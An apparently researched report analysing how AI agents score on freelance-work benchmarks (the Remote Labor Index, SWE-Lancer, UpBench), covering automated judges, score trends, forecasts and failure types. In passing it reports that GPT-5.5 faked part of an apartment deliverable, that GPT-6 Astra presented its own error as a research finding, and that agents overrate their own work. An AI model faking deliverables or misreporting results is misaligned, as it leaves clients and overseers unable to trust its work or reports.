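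In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an AI judge reviewed patent drafts and could send them back for revision. The paper separately compared the judge's assessments with a patent attorney's, and concluded that a better score from the AI judge does not by itself establish that an expert would find the draft better.

### Can automated grading be made to work?

Researchers have tried several ways to make automated judges more reliable. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes judges that only read what they are given from judges that look for further evidence themselves, which can open files and run programs. *Work Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a judge of the second kind for banking tasks. It has the same tools as the agent it grades, so it can run code to check the formulas in a spreadsheet. The RLI's automated judge was also of this kind, which shows that tools aren't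 enough if the judge can't use them well.

Giving an AI judge a correct solution to compare against can help, although the RLI's judge was given the professional's deliverable and still accepted far too much work. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents prepared neuroscience data for reuse, and both people and AI judges rated their decisions. Without a reference solution, the AI judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.25 with a human evaluator's, while two human evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.61. The paper found the AI judges useful once they had a reference, but even then they agreed more closely with each other (0.73) than with people. Using several AI judges instead of one may therefore just repeat the same mistakes.

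Another option is to break the verdict into smaller questions. *Work Agents* reports that in StartupBench, judging each rubric item in a separate session matched experts' verdicts more often than giving one overall verdict did. Mazeika and colleagues found nearly the opposite for people, but the two findings are compatible because small questions can make a judge more consistent without covering everything a client cares about.

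A judge that answers many small questions can also make many small errors. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of web pages built by AI, an automated judge matched the human verdict on 83.5% of 726 criteria. Each of the 30 problems has about 24 criteria, so the judge got around four wrong per problem. This may be tolerable in an average score, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But on the RLI one serious fault decides the outcome, so a single wrong answer could turn a failure into a success.

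*LH-Bench* (2026) shows even more clearly that single verdicts are less reliable than averages. Human and AI judges of long office and design tasks barely agreed on individual runs, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished output, but they made the same main division between stronger and weaker agents. The AI judges also separated the top two agents, which the human preferences did not. As in the RLI experiment, the automated scores were good enough to sort agents roughly, but not to decide whether a particular piece of work was acceptable.

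*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) takes the most cautious approach, avoiding AI judges wherever ordinary code can do the checking. If a deliverable contains measurable geometry, for example, a program measures it. Where a visual judgement is unavoidable, an AI usually answers narrow yes-or-no questions about an image, and code combines the answers into a score. A program that compared the 3D model with the apartment's measurements could probably have caught the faked bathroom, but it would be much less help in deciding whether the client would want to live with the design.

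## How have scores changed from one model generation to the next?

The table below combines all 20 RLI scores, because no single page lists them all. Scale AI's leaderboard had 15 entries in July 2026 but left out Grok 4, which Mazeika and colleagues had tested in October 2025. Anthropic published four more scores in November 2026. Human evaluators judged the first 16, but Anthropic does not name the judges of the last four on its product page.

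| Model | Developer | Result published | Score | Projects (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | October 2025 | 0.83% | 2 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | October 2025 | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | October 2025 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | October 2025 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | October 2025 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | October 2025 | 2.50% | 6 |
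| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Before mid-2026 | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, default setting | OpenAI | Before mid-2026 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium setting | OpenAI | Before mid-2026 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.5 | Butterfly Effect | Before mid-2026 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Butterfly Effect | Before mid-2026 | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Before mid-2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Before mid-2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
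| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Mid-2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Mid-2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Mid-2026 | 15.8% (first listed as 16.1%) | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9 November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

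The project counts are calculated from the percentages. All four of Anthropic's figures match a whole number of projects out of 240, as a single run of the test would produce. An average over several runs usually would not match a whole number. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, which is not the model's highest setting.

Several important models have no score in any of these sources, including Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, and every open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run). Anthropic's table includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon but gives no RLI score for it, so Google's latest score is still Gemini 3 Pro's 1.25%. All seven scores since mid-2026 are for Anthropic and OpenAI models.

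### Why Fable 5 went from 16.1% to 15.8%

Many articles, including the newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 6 July 2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The later figure of 15.8% therefore does not mean that the agent got worse. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have completed 35 of 240, or 14.6%, which is the worst case The Decoder reports.

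Anthropic later restored access, and the leaderboard score became 15.8%, or 38 of 240. Presumably the evaluators finished the remaining 22 projects and accepted three, a rate of 13.6%, which is close to the rate on the first 218. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the missing projects as evenly spread over fields and levels of difficulty, which is consistent with the similar rates.

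### Gains within each model family

Version numbers poorly predict how much a score will rise. Fable 5.1 completed 5 more projects than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 completed 56 more than Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's Opus series, the number of completed projects rose from 9 (Opus 4.5) to 10 (Opus 4.6), 20 (Opus 4.8) and 51 (Opus 5.5). For OpenAI's main models, it rose from 4 (GPT-5) to 6 (GPT-5.2 at its better setting), 15 (GPT-5.5) and 50 (GPT-6 Astra).

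Scores in the Opus and GPT series therefore changed in a similar way. Neither series gained more than two projects from its first result to its second, but both at least doubled their scores in mid-2026 and again by November. The mid-2026 gains coincided with a much better setup, so not all of those gains came from the new models.

Scores barely changed in the other two families with more than one result. Manus went from 6 projects to 7 over three versions, and Gemini went from 2 to 3 over two. The Decoder points out that Gemini 3 Pro scored below much older systems, so a newer model doesn't necessarily do better at this work. However, neither family has a result from the new setup.

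The automation rate gives no partial credit, so when agents complete only a handful of projects, they can easily improve without raising it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculated an *Elo score*, a rating based on which of two agents' deliverables evaluators preferred. They set the human professionals' score at 1,000, and a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 that evaluators would prefer the higher scorer's work. In October 2025, the agents ranged from 411 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 509 (Manus). That 98-point gap means evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time.

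Mazeika and colleagues saw steady progress in these ratings, because newer models generally ranked above older ones. The top-ranked agent, Manus, was an exception. It produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, but ranked above both.

### What the dates refer to

The dates in the table are when the scores were published, which can be months after the agent did the work. For Manus the delay was about four months, although it produced some of its deliverables in September. The leaderboard gives no test dates. Some of its model names include a date, such as 11 December 2025 for GPT-5.2, but this identifies the model version and shows only that the test happened later.

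Scores can also come out weeks after the model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), but its RLI score appeared seven weeks later, in the November table. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers several tests of professional work but not the RLI.

These delays make the rise in November look more sudden than it was. The best score jumped from 38 projects to 99 in one day by publication date, but by the models' release dates it was 43 at the start of September, 51 on 22 September and 99 on 9 November. Most of the rise, 48 projects, still came in the seven weeks after 22 September.

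The first part of the rise was also uneven. The best score went from 6 projects (2.5%) to 10 over several rounds of testing, then to 38 (15.8%) in the mid-2026 update. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the best rate had "more than quadrupled in under eight months", which considerably understates the more than sixfold increase from 2.5% to 15.8%.

### Three ways to measure the same rise

The calculations below use the best score on three dates: 6 projects on 30 October 2025, when Scale AI last updated the original leaderboard; 38 projects on 6 July 2026, the date of Clark's newsletter; and 99 projects on 9 November 2026. These dates are 8.2 and 4.1 months apart. The July date may be a week or two late, but this makes little difference.

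The simplest measure of change is percentage points. The rate rose by 13.3 points in the first interval, or 1.6 a month, and by 25.4 points in the second, or 6.1 a month, which is almost four times as fast.

A *doubling time* measures how long the rate takes to double if it grows by the same proportion every month:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(new rate / old rate)

Measured by doubling time, progress did not speed up from the first interval to the second. In the first, the rate grew by a factor of 6.33 (38/6) over 8.2 months, doubling every 3.1 months on average. In the second, it grew by a factor of 2.61 (99/38) over 4.1 months, doubling every 3.0 months on average.

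The third measure starts with the *odds*, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In October 2025 the odds were 6 to 234, or about 1 to 39. They rose to 38 to 202 (about 1 to 5.3) in July and 99 to 141 (about 1 to 1.4) in November. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of this ratio:

log-odds = ln(successes / failures)

The values at the three dates were −3.66, −1.67 and −0.35. They rose by 1.99 in the first interval (0.24 a month) and by 1.32 in the second (0.32 a month), so progress on this scale sped up by about a third.

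| Measure | October 2025 to July 2026 | July to November 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points per month | 1.6 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Doubling time | 3.1 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Increase in log-odds per month | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The constant doubling time depends on the choice of dates. If Manus's score is dated to mid-June 2025, when Manus did most of the work, the first doubling time becomes 4.8 months instead of 3.1, and growth would have sped up on all three scales. The curve also rests on only three points and doesn't show the long flat stretches between updates.

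### Why a doubling time stops working

A doubling time does not suit an automation rate, because the rate cannot go above 100%. From 41.3%, it can double only once more, to 82.5%. If it kept growing at the past year's pace, it would reach 100% in early March 2027 and pass 600% by November 2027, which is impossible.

Log-odds avoid this problem, because no increase in them can push the rate past 100%. They also work the same way at both ends of the scale. A rise from 2.5% to 5%, which doubles the successes, and a rise from 95% to 97.5%, which halves the failures, both count as an increase of 0.72.

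If log-odds rise at a steady rate *b*, the automation rate *p* follows an S-shaped curve, and its proportional growth rate is *b*(1 − *p*). When *p* is tiny, this is close to *b*, so the curve looks exponential, and someone who measured only this part would see a steady doubling time with no sign that it would lengthen. As *p* rises, proportional growth slows. At the past year's average *b* of 0.27 a month, the doubling time implied by the curve is about 2.6 months when the automation rate is 2.5%, and 4.4 months when it is 41.3%.

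The log-odds scale assumes that agents can eventually complete every project, but the true ceiling may be lower. A second human freelancer, given the same briefs, would probably not match the first one's work every time, and some projects may have faults that make success nearly impossible. With a ceiling of 80%, the same method would put the rate at about 78% in November 2027, compared with 95% with a ceiling of 100%. The scores so far are too low to show which ceiling is closer to the truth.

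### What the trend implies for the coming year

The table below extends each trend by 12 months from November 2026, at the average pace of the past year. The last column repeats the calculation without Fable 5.2, which makes Opus 5.5's 21.3% the best score.

| What stays constant | Rate in November 2027, from 41.3% | Rate in November 2027, from 21.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points per month | 79% | 40% |
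| Doubling time | Impossible (passes 100% in March) | Impossible (passes 100% in August) |
| Increase in log-odds per month | 95% | 73% |

The forecast depends heavily on both the choice of scale and a single model, Fable 5.2. Removing that model lowers the two possible forecasts by 39 and 22 points. It's also unclear whether the November and mid-2026 scores came from the same setup, and a change in setup would affect the trend.

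In July 2026, extrapolating from only the first two points would have predicted a best score on 9 November of 22.6% assuming a constant rise in percentage points, 34.0% assuming a constant rise in log-odds, and 40.3% assuming a constant doubling time. The actual best score was 41.3%, so the doubling-time prediction would have been by far the closest.

But seven weeks earlier, the straight line would have been the most accurate method and the doubling time the least. For 22 September, the straight line would have predicted 20.0%, the doubling time 28.2% and the other method 26.0%. The best model in the table released by then was Opus 5.5, at 21.3%. The doubling time's success in November therefore depends entirely on Fable 5.2, and is weak evidence that scores grow exponentially.

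For the coming year, log-odds are still the most sensible of the three methods, because they cannot predict a score above 100% and they allow for a slowdown near the top. A range of about 40% to 95% reflects the uncertainty better than any single figure. Scores would land at the lower end only if the next year's models improved no faster than Opus 5.5's score suggests, and Fable 5.2's score proved to be a fluke or the product of an unusual setup.

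### What people expected

Dated numerical forecasts of the RLI rate are hard to find, and the researchers closest to the test have mostly predicted only the direction of change. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues expected models to perform better in scaffolds tailored more closely to them. Scores rose after the scaffolds changed in mid-2026, which fits this prediction, although the models were also new.

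In February 2026, Brand and Burnham expected AI to become more useful in practice as RLI scores rose, but they did not think even high scores would mean AI could take over whole digital professions. Their forecast does not cover how soon high scores would arrive. A score of 41.3% is too low to test it, because agents still fail most of the projects.

Forecasters often base numerical predictions on a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They then project how quickly that horizon will grow. If it doubled from ten hours to twenty, for example, a forecaster could count how many RLI projects take people less than twenty hours. The Center for AI Safety tried this kind of analysis on the RLI and found that it fitted the results poorly, because agents do no worse on projects that take people longer.

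## Which kinds of freelance work do agents complete, and which do they fail?

The six agents in the October 2025 tests made 1,440 attempts and succeeded 25 times. Several agents may have completed the same project, so together they may have completed fewer than 25 different projects. Most of the successes came from a few kinds of work.

Mazeika and colleagues describe the projects that agents completed as mainly creative, especially audio and images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also designed logos and advertisements, and Manus produced an accepted version of the two Halloween advertisements. Outside creative work, agents wrote reports, collected data from websites and wrote code for interactive charts.

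These jobs suited the agents of 2025 because the hard part was mostly handling text or making a single picture. An image generator can produce nearly a whole advertisement from a good description, and a language model can write the code for a web chart directly.

### What was wrong with the rejected work

To find out why the other attempts failed, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations into four groups.

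| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made from basic shapes, robotic voice-overs, web games that work but look amateurish |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

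The shares add up to 113.7% because some deliverables had more than one fault. Mazeika and colleagues assigned at least one fault to every deliverable, so at most 13.7% can have had two or more. That is surprisingly few for such poor work, likely because evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. An evaluator who couldn't open a video, for example, couldn't hear that its voice-over sounded robotic. The table therefore probably understates how common poor quality and inconsistencies were, since both take longer to notice than a broken file.

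A large share of the failures had little to do with professional skill. Between 40% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete, corrupted or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A careful person with no training in design could have caught most of these problems by opening each file and comparing it with the brief. However, a complete, working version might still have failed for poor quality.

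### Why agents did not catch their mistakes

Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their work. The problem was worst in architecture, game development and web development, where checking the work requires looking at the result or interacting with it.

Code that cleans a spreadsheet is fairly easy for an agent to check. It runs the code and reads the output as text. If the program crashes, an error message usually shows which line is faulty, and the agent can change that line and try again as many times as its budget allows.

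A floor plan file opens normally even if a wall is in the wrong place, so the agent gets no error message. To find the mistake, it has to open the plan in drawing software, take a screenshot, compare it with the client's sketch and notice the difference. It then has to work out which coordinates to change. An error at any of these steps can leave the wall where it was or move it further from the correct position.

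Games are even harder because they move, and an agent that works from screenshots sees only still pictures between its actions. For "Mega Merge", the web game about combining falling objects, the agent could confirm that the code contained a rule for bouncing. But it had to play the game to find out whether the bounce looked natural or the merging sound came at the right moment.

Inconsistencies also often arise because an image generator makes each picture separately, so three pictures of one house can show three slightly different houses. Rendering all three from a single 3D model avoids this, but building the model is much harder. GPT-5.5's faked bathroom avoided the same difficulty.

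Giving agents a way to look at their work did not help much in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was instructed to take and inspect screenshots of its files, completed 5 projects. Grok 4 also completed 5, working from the command line. GPT-5 completed 4 projects from the command line and only 2 when it could use a desktop. These differences are far too small to show that a desktop made agents worse, but it clearly did not help them complete many more projects. The models seem to have lacked the skill to use what they saw.

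The agents may also not have tried to check their work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examine it critically, so in mid-2026 it added a second agent to act as the client. The evaluators' comments don't show which explanation applies, because a misplaced wall looks the same whether the agent missed it, saw it but couldn't fix it, or never checked.

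### Three projects in mid-2026

The Center for AI Safety published its mid-2026 scores along with examples of how GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had handled three visual projects of the sort that agents had struggled with in 2025.

The first client had an engagement ring with a rectangular emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, a long oval with pointed ends. The agents received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, had a simple rounded shape that looked low-effort.

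The second project was a 60-second animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services. The only input file was a recording of the voice-over, so the agents had to invent the scenes and characters and match them to the speech. Mazeika and colleagues show Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at what appears to be the same job among the failures of 2025. The newer models' animations moved more smoothly and matched the timing of the voice-over better.

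The third was the apartment with the redesigned bathroom. The client wanted a great deal of work:

- three bathroom designs, each with at least three pictures and a board showing the materials
- six furniture layouts
- four technical plans for the chosen layout, covering lighting, the toilet installation, electrical equipment and floor finishes
- a clean digital tracing of the official floor plan

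That comes to at least 23 drawings and images, besides the 3D files. The official plan was in metric units, but the client wanted the furniture layouts in feet and inches. The newer AI models drew more accurate floor plans and built more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5 did best of the three.

The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept any of Fable 5's three deliverables as finished work. This is consistent with Fable 5's 15.8% completion rate across all projects. At that rate, three projects picked at random would all be failures about 60% of the time (0.842³ = 0.60).

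The examples are more useful for showing how the failures had changed. An 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one is far from acceptable, whereas a ring with clumsy prongs may need only one part redesigned. If many of Fable 5's failures were this close to acceptable, a modest improvement in the next models could have raised the automation rate a lot, but three chosen examples can't establish how many were.

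### What is known about the models of late 2026

Anthropic's product page and Scale AI's leaderboard each list a single overall RLI score per model, with no breakdown by kind of work. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, but these scores don't show whether the gain came from games, floor plans, logos or a mix of categories. The organisations that run the test know every project's category, so they could publish counts by category without revealing the private briefs.

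The other scores in Anthropic's table offer some indirect evidence. On Chartography, a test of reading charts by eye, Fable 5.1 scored 44.8% and Fable 5.2 73.4%. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, the score rose from 83.5% to 89.3%. An agent needs to read images and control software to inspect a floor plan, so these gains may have helped.

But they can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on Chartography, close to Fable 5.2, but completed half as many RLI projects. Reading a chart correctly is a different skill from noticing that a room looks wrong and knowing how to fix it. Claude Opus 5.5 was about two points behind Fable 5.2 on OSWorld and also completed about half as many projects.

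In the announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, and says it can make animations and educational videos with sound by writing code. Anthropic also says the model's vision has improved, and mentions three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. If the claims about animation are also true for freelance briefs, jobs like the tree-service advertisement should have become easier. But Anthropic is selling the model and has an incentive to choose its best examples, and none of these claims comes with a success rate on RLI projects.

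In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents using slightly older models on five kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Agents generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

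Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. But when the researchers asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it had difficulty deciding what to leave out and crammed in too much information to be clear. A human designer given the same task produced a simple chart.

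Hong and colleagues also describe an agent failing to check its work on a text-only task. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of recognizing them as a sign of error.

The two sets of results suggest that what a job demands predicts an agent's success better than the job's category does. An agent is more likely to succeed if the client has specified the result closely and the agent can check it by running a program or reading text. It is less likely to succeed if the result depends on taste, or if someone has to watch, listen to or play the work to find its faults. This comparison is limited because salaried research work differs from freelance projects, and Epoch AI's tests provide little evidence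 about audio or architecture.

### Why longer projects are not harder

One might expect agents to do worse on bigger jobs. Suppose an agent got each of the 23 drawings and images in the apartment project right 95% of the time, and a mistake in one did not affect the others. It would get all 23 right only 31% of the time (0.95²³). With 90% accuracy on each, it would get them all right 9% of the time.

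Time-horizon analysis builds on this idea. Researchers run an agent on tasks that people have timed and fit a curve to the results, for instance this one:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* ln *t*

Here *t* is the human completion time, *a* reflects how capable the agent is, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* is usually the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. At that length the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is *e*^(*a*/*b*). With *a* = 2.3, *b* = 1 and time in hours, the horizon is about 10 hours. The agent would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of 100-hour tasks.

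On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human completion time and found that each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The time-horizon method can't work under those conditions. If success doesn't change with length, *b* is zero and the formula for the horizon divides by zero. If success rises with length, the formula gives a length *above* which the agent usually succeeds, but a time horizon is meant to be the length below which it usually succeeds.

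The 2025 RLI results fit this finding. The projects that the six agents completed were priced at $5,768 in total, counting a project once for each agent that completed it. That averages $231 per success, slightly above the median price of $200 for the whole test. Price and completion time are closely related on the RLI, so the agents do not seem to have succeeded only on the smallest jobs.

The time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. According to the Center for AI Safety, transcribing music and playtesting a game (playing it to find problems) are quick for a skilled person but beyond current models. Transcription requires hearing pitch and rhythm precisely, and playtesting requires reacting in real time. Coding and digital art can take a person many hours, yet models finish some of this work in minutes. An illustrator spends much of that time drawing, while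 an image generator produces the whole picture at once.

The Center for AI Safety still accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within some fields, such as coding. Mixing different kinds of work in the RLI could hide the same effect. Suppose an agent completes 40% of short illustration jobs and 30% of long ones, but only 10% of short transcription jobs and 5% of long ones. If transcription makes up 80% of short projects and 40% of long ones, and illustration makes up the rest, the agent will complete 16% of short projects and 20% of long ones, even though length makes both kinds of work harder. Checking for this would require separate curves for each kind of work, but the Center for AI Safety has published only one curve per model.

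The curves are also fairly imprecise. Completion times are known for about 202 of the 240 projects. Dividing these into four equal groups would give Fable 5 roughly 8 successes among 50 projects in each, which is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 29%. A gentle decline could easily go unnoticed, though a steep one would be hard to miss. With *b* = 1, for example, an agent that completed 35% of three-hour projects would complete only 5% of 30-hour ones.

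### How much a single category can show

Even if Scale AI published results for every category, readers could learn little about most kinds of work, because the 23 categories average about 10 projects each. Music composition, which Mazeika and colleagues count separately in one chart, makes up roughly 6% of the test, or about 14 projects.

The table below assumes that the projects in each category are a random sample of similar work. The middle column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate when an agent completes 40% of the projects. The last column gives the highest plausible true rate when the agent completes none, by the same 5% rule used for the limit on wrongly failed projects.

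| Projects in the category | True rate if the agent completes 40% | Highest plausible rate if it completes none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% to 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 17% to 69% | 26% |
| 20 | 22% to 61% | 14% |
| 30 | 25% to 58% | 10% |

An agent that fails all five projects in a category might still complete nearly half of such work in general. With 30 projects the estimate is more precise, but an agent that completes 40% of them might still fail three-quarters of such work in general, or complete more than half of it.

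The low scores of 2025 made this problem worse. An agent that completed 2.5% of every kind of work would have had a 70% chance of completing none of the 14 or so music compositions. Failing every project in a category was therefore normal, and is almost no evidence of whether that category was especially hard. The list of 2025 successes is more useful for identifying work that agents could do than for ruling out work they couldn't.

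Comparing many small categories can also mislead, because some will look unusually easy or hard by chance. Suppose Fable 5.2 had the same 41.3% chance of completing every project, and each of the 23 categories contained 10 projects. There would be a 79% chance that it completed at least 7 of the 10 projects in at least one category, and a 60% chance that it completed no more than 1 of the 10 in at least one category. Readers could wrongly conclude that AI was much better at some professions than others.

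Larger groups would give more reliable answers. If researchers divided the projects into three groups of 80 by how an agent can check the work (reading text, looking at still images, or watching, listening and playing), a score near 41% would be accurate to within about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large gap between written and interactive work, but it would not show whether architects or animators are more at risk of losing work to agents.

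## What do other tests built on paid work show?

Agents score very differently across tests based on paid work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed at most 6 of the RLI's 240 projects (2.5%), but it passed 74.6% of the freelance coding problems it attempted in SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI test. Much of the gap comes from differences in which jobs the tests include and what counts as finishing them.

### SWE-Lancer and jobs that a program can check

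OpenAI published SWE-Lancer in February 2025, eight months before the RLI came out. It contains 1,488 software tasks from Upwork worth about $1 million in total, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of research on AI and programming. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer*, a page that tracks scores on the test, lists prices from $50 for fixing a bug to $32,000 for building a feature. The average price is about $672, close to the RLI's $633.

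In some tasks, the agent reads about a problem in a program and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, to fix it. End-to-end tests then check whether the patch works. These scripts operate the whole program as a user would, for example by filling in a form and checking that the right page appears. In the remaining tasks, the agent acts as a manager. It reads several proposals for solving a problem and succeeds if it picks the one that the engineering manager on the original job picked.

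*SWE-Manager* (2026), a paper on choosing between proposals, explains that researchers report both the share of tasks a model gets right and the share of the total pay it would have earned. The two can differ a lot because a single $32,000 feature pays as much as 640 of the cheapest bug fixes, at $50 each.

The manager tasks are a weak test of whether AI can do a freelance job because the model chooses a proposal instead of producing a deliverable. A model that guessed among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time. The coding tasks are much closer to the RLI, since the agent has to produce something that works.

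Among early models, LLM Stats lists GPT-4o at 32.6% and GPT-4.5 at 37.3%. These scores don't separate coding from management, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's later ones, which are for "IC Diamond", a set of 237 coding problems (IC stands for individual contributor, a programmer who doesn't manage others). *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 69.7% for GPT-5.1 and 74.6% for GPT-5.2. Two months later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

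According to a footnote to the GPT-5.2 results, OpenAI left out 40 of the 237 problems because they did not run on its systems. GPT-5.2 solved about 147 of the remaining 197, or 74.6%. Over all 237 problems, its score would be 62% if it had failed the missing 40 and 79% if it had solved them all. OpenAI repeated the 74.6% figure next to the newer model's score in February 2026, so it probably left out the same problems when it tested that model.

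It's unclear whether OpenAI still uses SWE-Lancer. Scores from after February 2026 are hard to find. That month, OpenAI put the test in an appendix and named four others as its measures of coding, agentic and real-world ability. The best model scores above 80%, so the test may no longer distinguish new models well.

High scores on SWE-Lancer fit the pattern in the RLI, where agents do best at work they can check by running a program. They also show that price alone doesn't make a job hard for AI, since the average job costs about the same in both benchmarks. However, a patch can pass every test and still be messy code that the client's programmers struggle to maintain.

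### How Upwork chose and graded its jobs

Upwork's UpBench covers more kinds of work than SWE-Lancer, but its jobs were chosen to be easy. Yi and colleagues started with fixed-price jobs that had a single handover and that a client had paid for. Freelancers experienced in each field checked that the job post contained everything needed to do the work and did not reveal personal information, and a second expert confirmed each selection. The resulting 322 jobs come from eight fields, including accounting, engineering, translation and writing.

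According to Upwork, nine-tenths of the jobs in UpBench had budgets between $10 and $200, whereas half of the RLI's projects cost $200 or more. Simple jobs like UpBench's make up less than 6% of the value of work on Upwork, according to the press release that announced the results (Upwork, 2025). The company chose them because they "would give an agent some kind of traction", it said in VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners but fail*. UpBench's completion rates are therefore not reliable estimates for Upwork as a whole.

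For each job, an expert wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Freelancers then marked the AI's work against the rubric. Yi and colleagues count a job as completed only if the work passes every critical and important criterion. Upwork's website gives a stricter definition that requires the work to meet all the criteria, but the published rates come from the paper and presumably follow its rule.

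A person had to be able to check each criterion in a minute or two, and Yi and colleagues told the experts to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality". The RLI team tried a very similar method and abandoned it, and one of Upwork's sample jobs shows why. A client wanted five or six screens designed for a booking app, and the main criteria cover the number of screens, the standard fields, a consistent style and general usability. A set of dull, amateurish screens could probably pass.

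Good work can also fail a rubric that requires details missing from the job post. For a medical blog post, one "important" criterion requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat", and another requires the name of a particular doctor. The job post includes neither, and the client promises to send the topic later, so an agent could write an excellent article about asthma and fail.

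The paper is unclear about whether the agents saw the rubric. Its pseudocode (a program-like outline of the procedure) gives them the rubric with the job, but the description of their inputs mentions only the job post, attachments and earlier submissions. This matters because agents with the rubric knew in advance how their work would be marked, while some jobs were nearly impossible to pass without it.

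The all-or-nothing rule also makes simple jobs harder than they look. If a job has ten required criteria and an agent has an independent 85% chance of meeting each one, it will complete about 20% of such jobs (0.85¹⁰).

### What "up to 70%" means

Yi and colleagues tested three models, first alone and then with feedback from evaluators. When a job failed, the agent received the evaluator's comments on each criterion and tried again. The evaluators did not edit the work, and spent about 20 minutes on each round of feedback, according to VentureBeat. The job counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

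| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% (128 jobs) | 51.2% (165) | 11.5 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% (64) | 32.3% (104) | 12.4 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% (63) | 33.5% (108) | 14.0 | 71% |

Upwork announced in a press release that working with people raised completion rates "by up to 70%", but gave no baseline. The figure is almost certainly GPT-5's relative gain. With human help, GPT-5 completed 45 more jobs than the 63 it had completed alone, a 71% increase. Its completion rate rose by only 14 percentage points, and it still failed two jobs in three.

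Secondary reports make this easy to misread. *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) repeats the figure without a baseline. A heading in VentureBeat's article says feedback boosts completion rates "up to 70%", which sounds as if agents completed 70% of the jobs, but the best overall rate was 51.2%. VentureBeat also reports that Claude rose from 64% to 93% in data science, but that category has only 14 jobs, so the rise is from 9 to 13.

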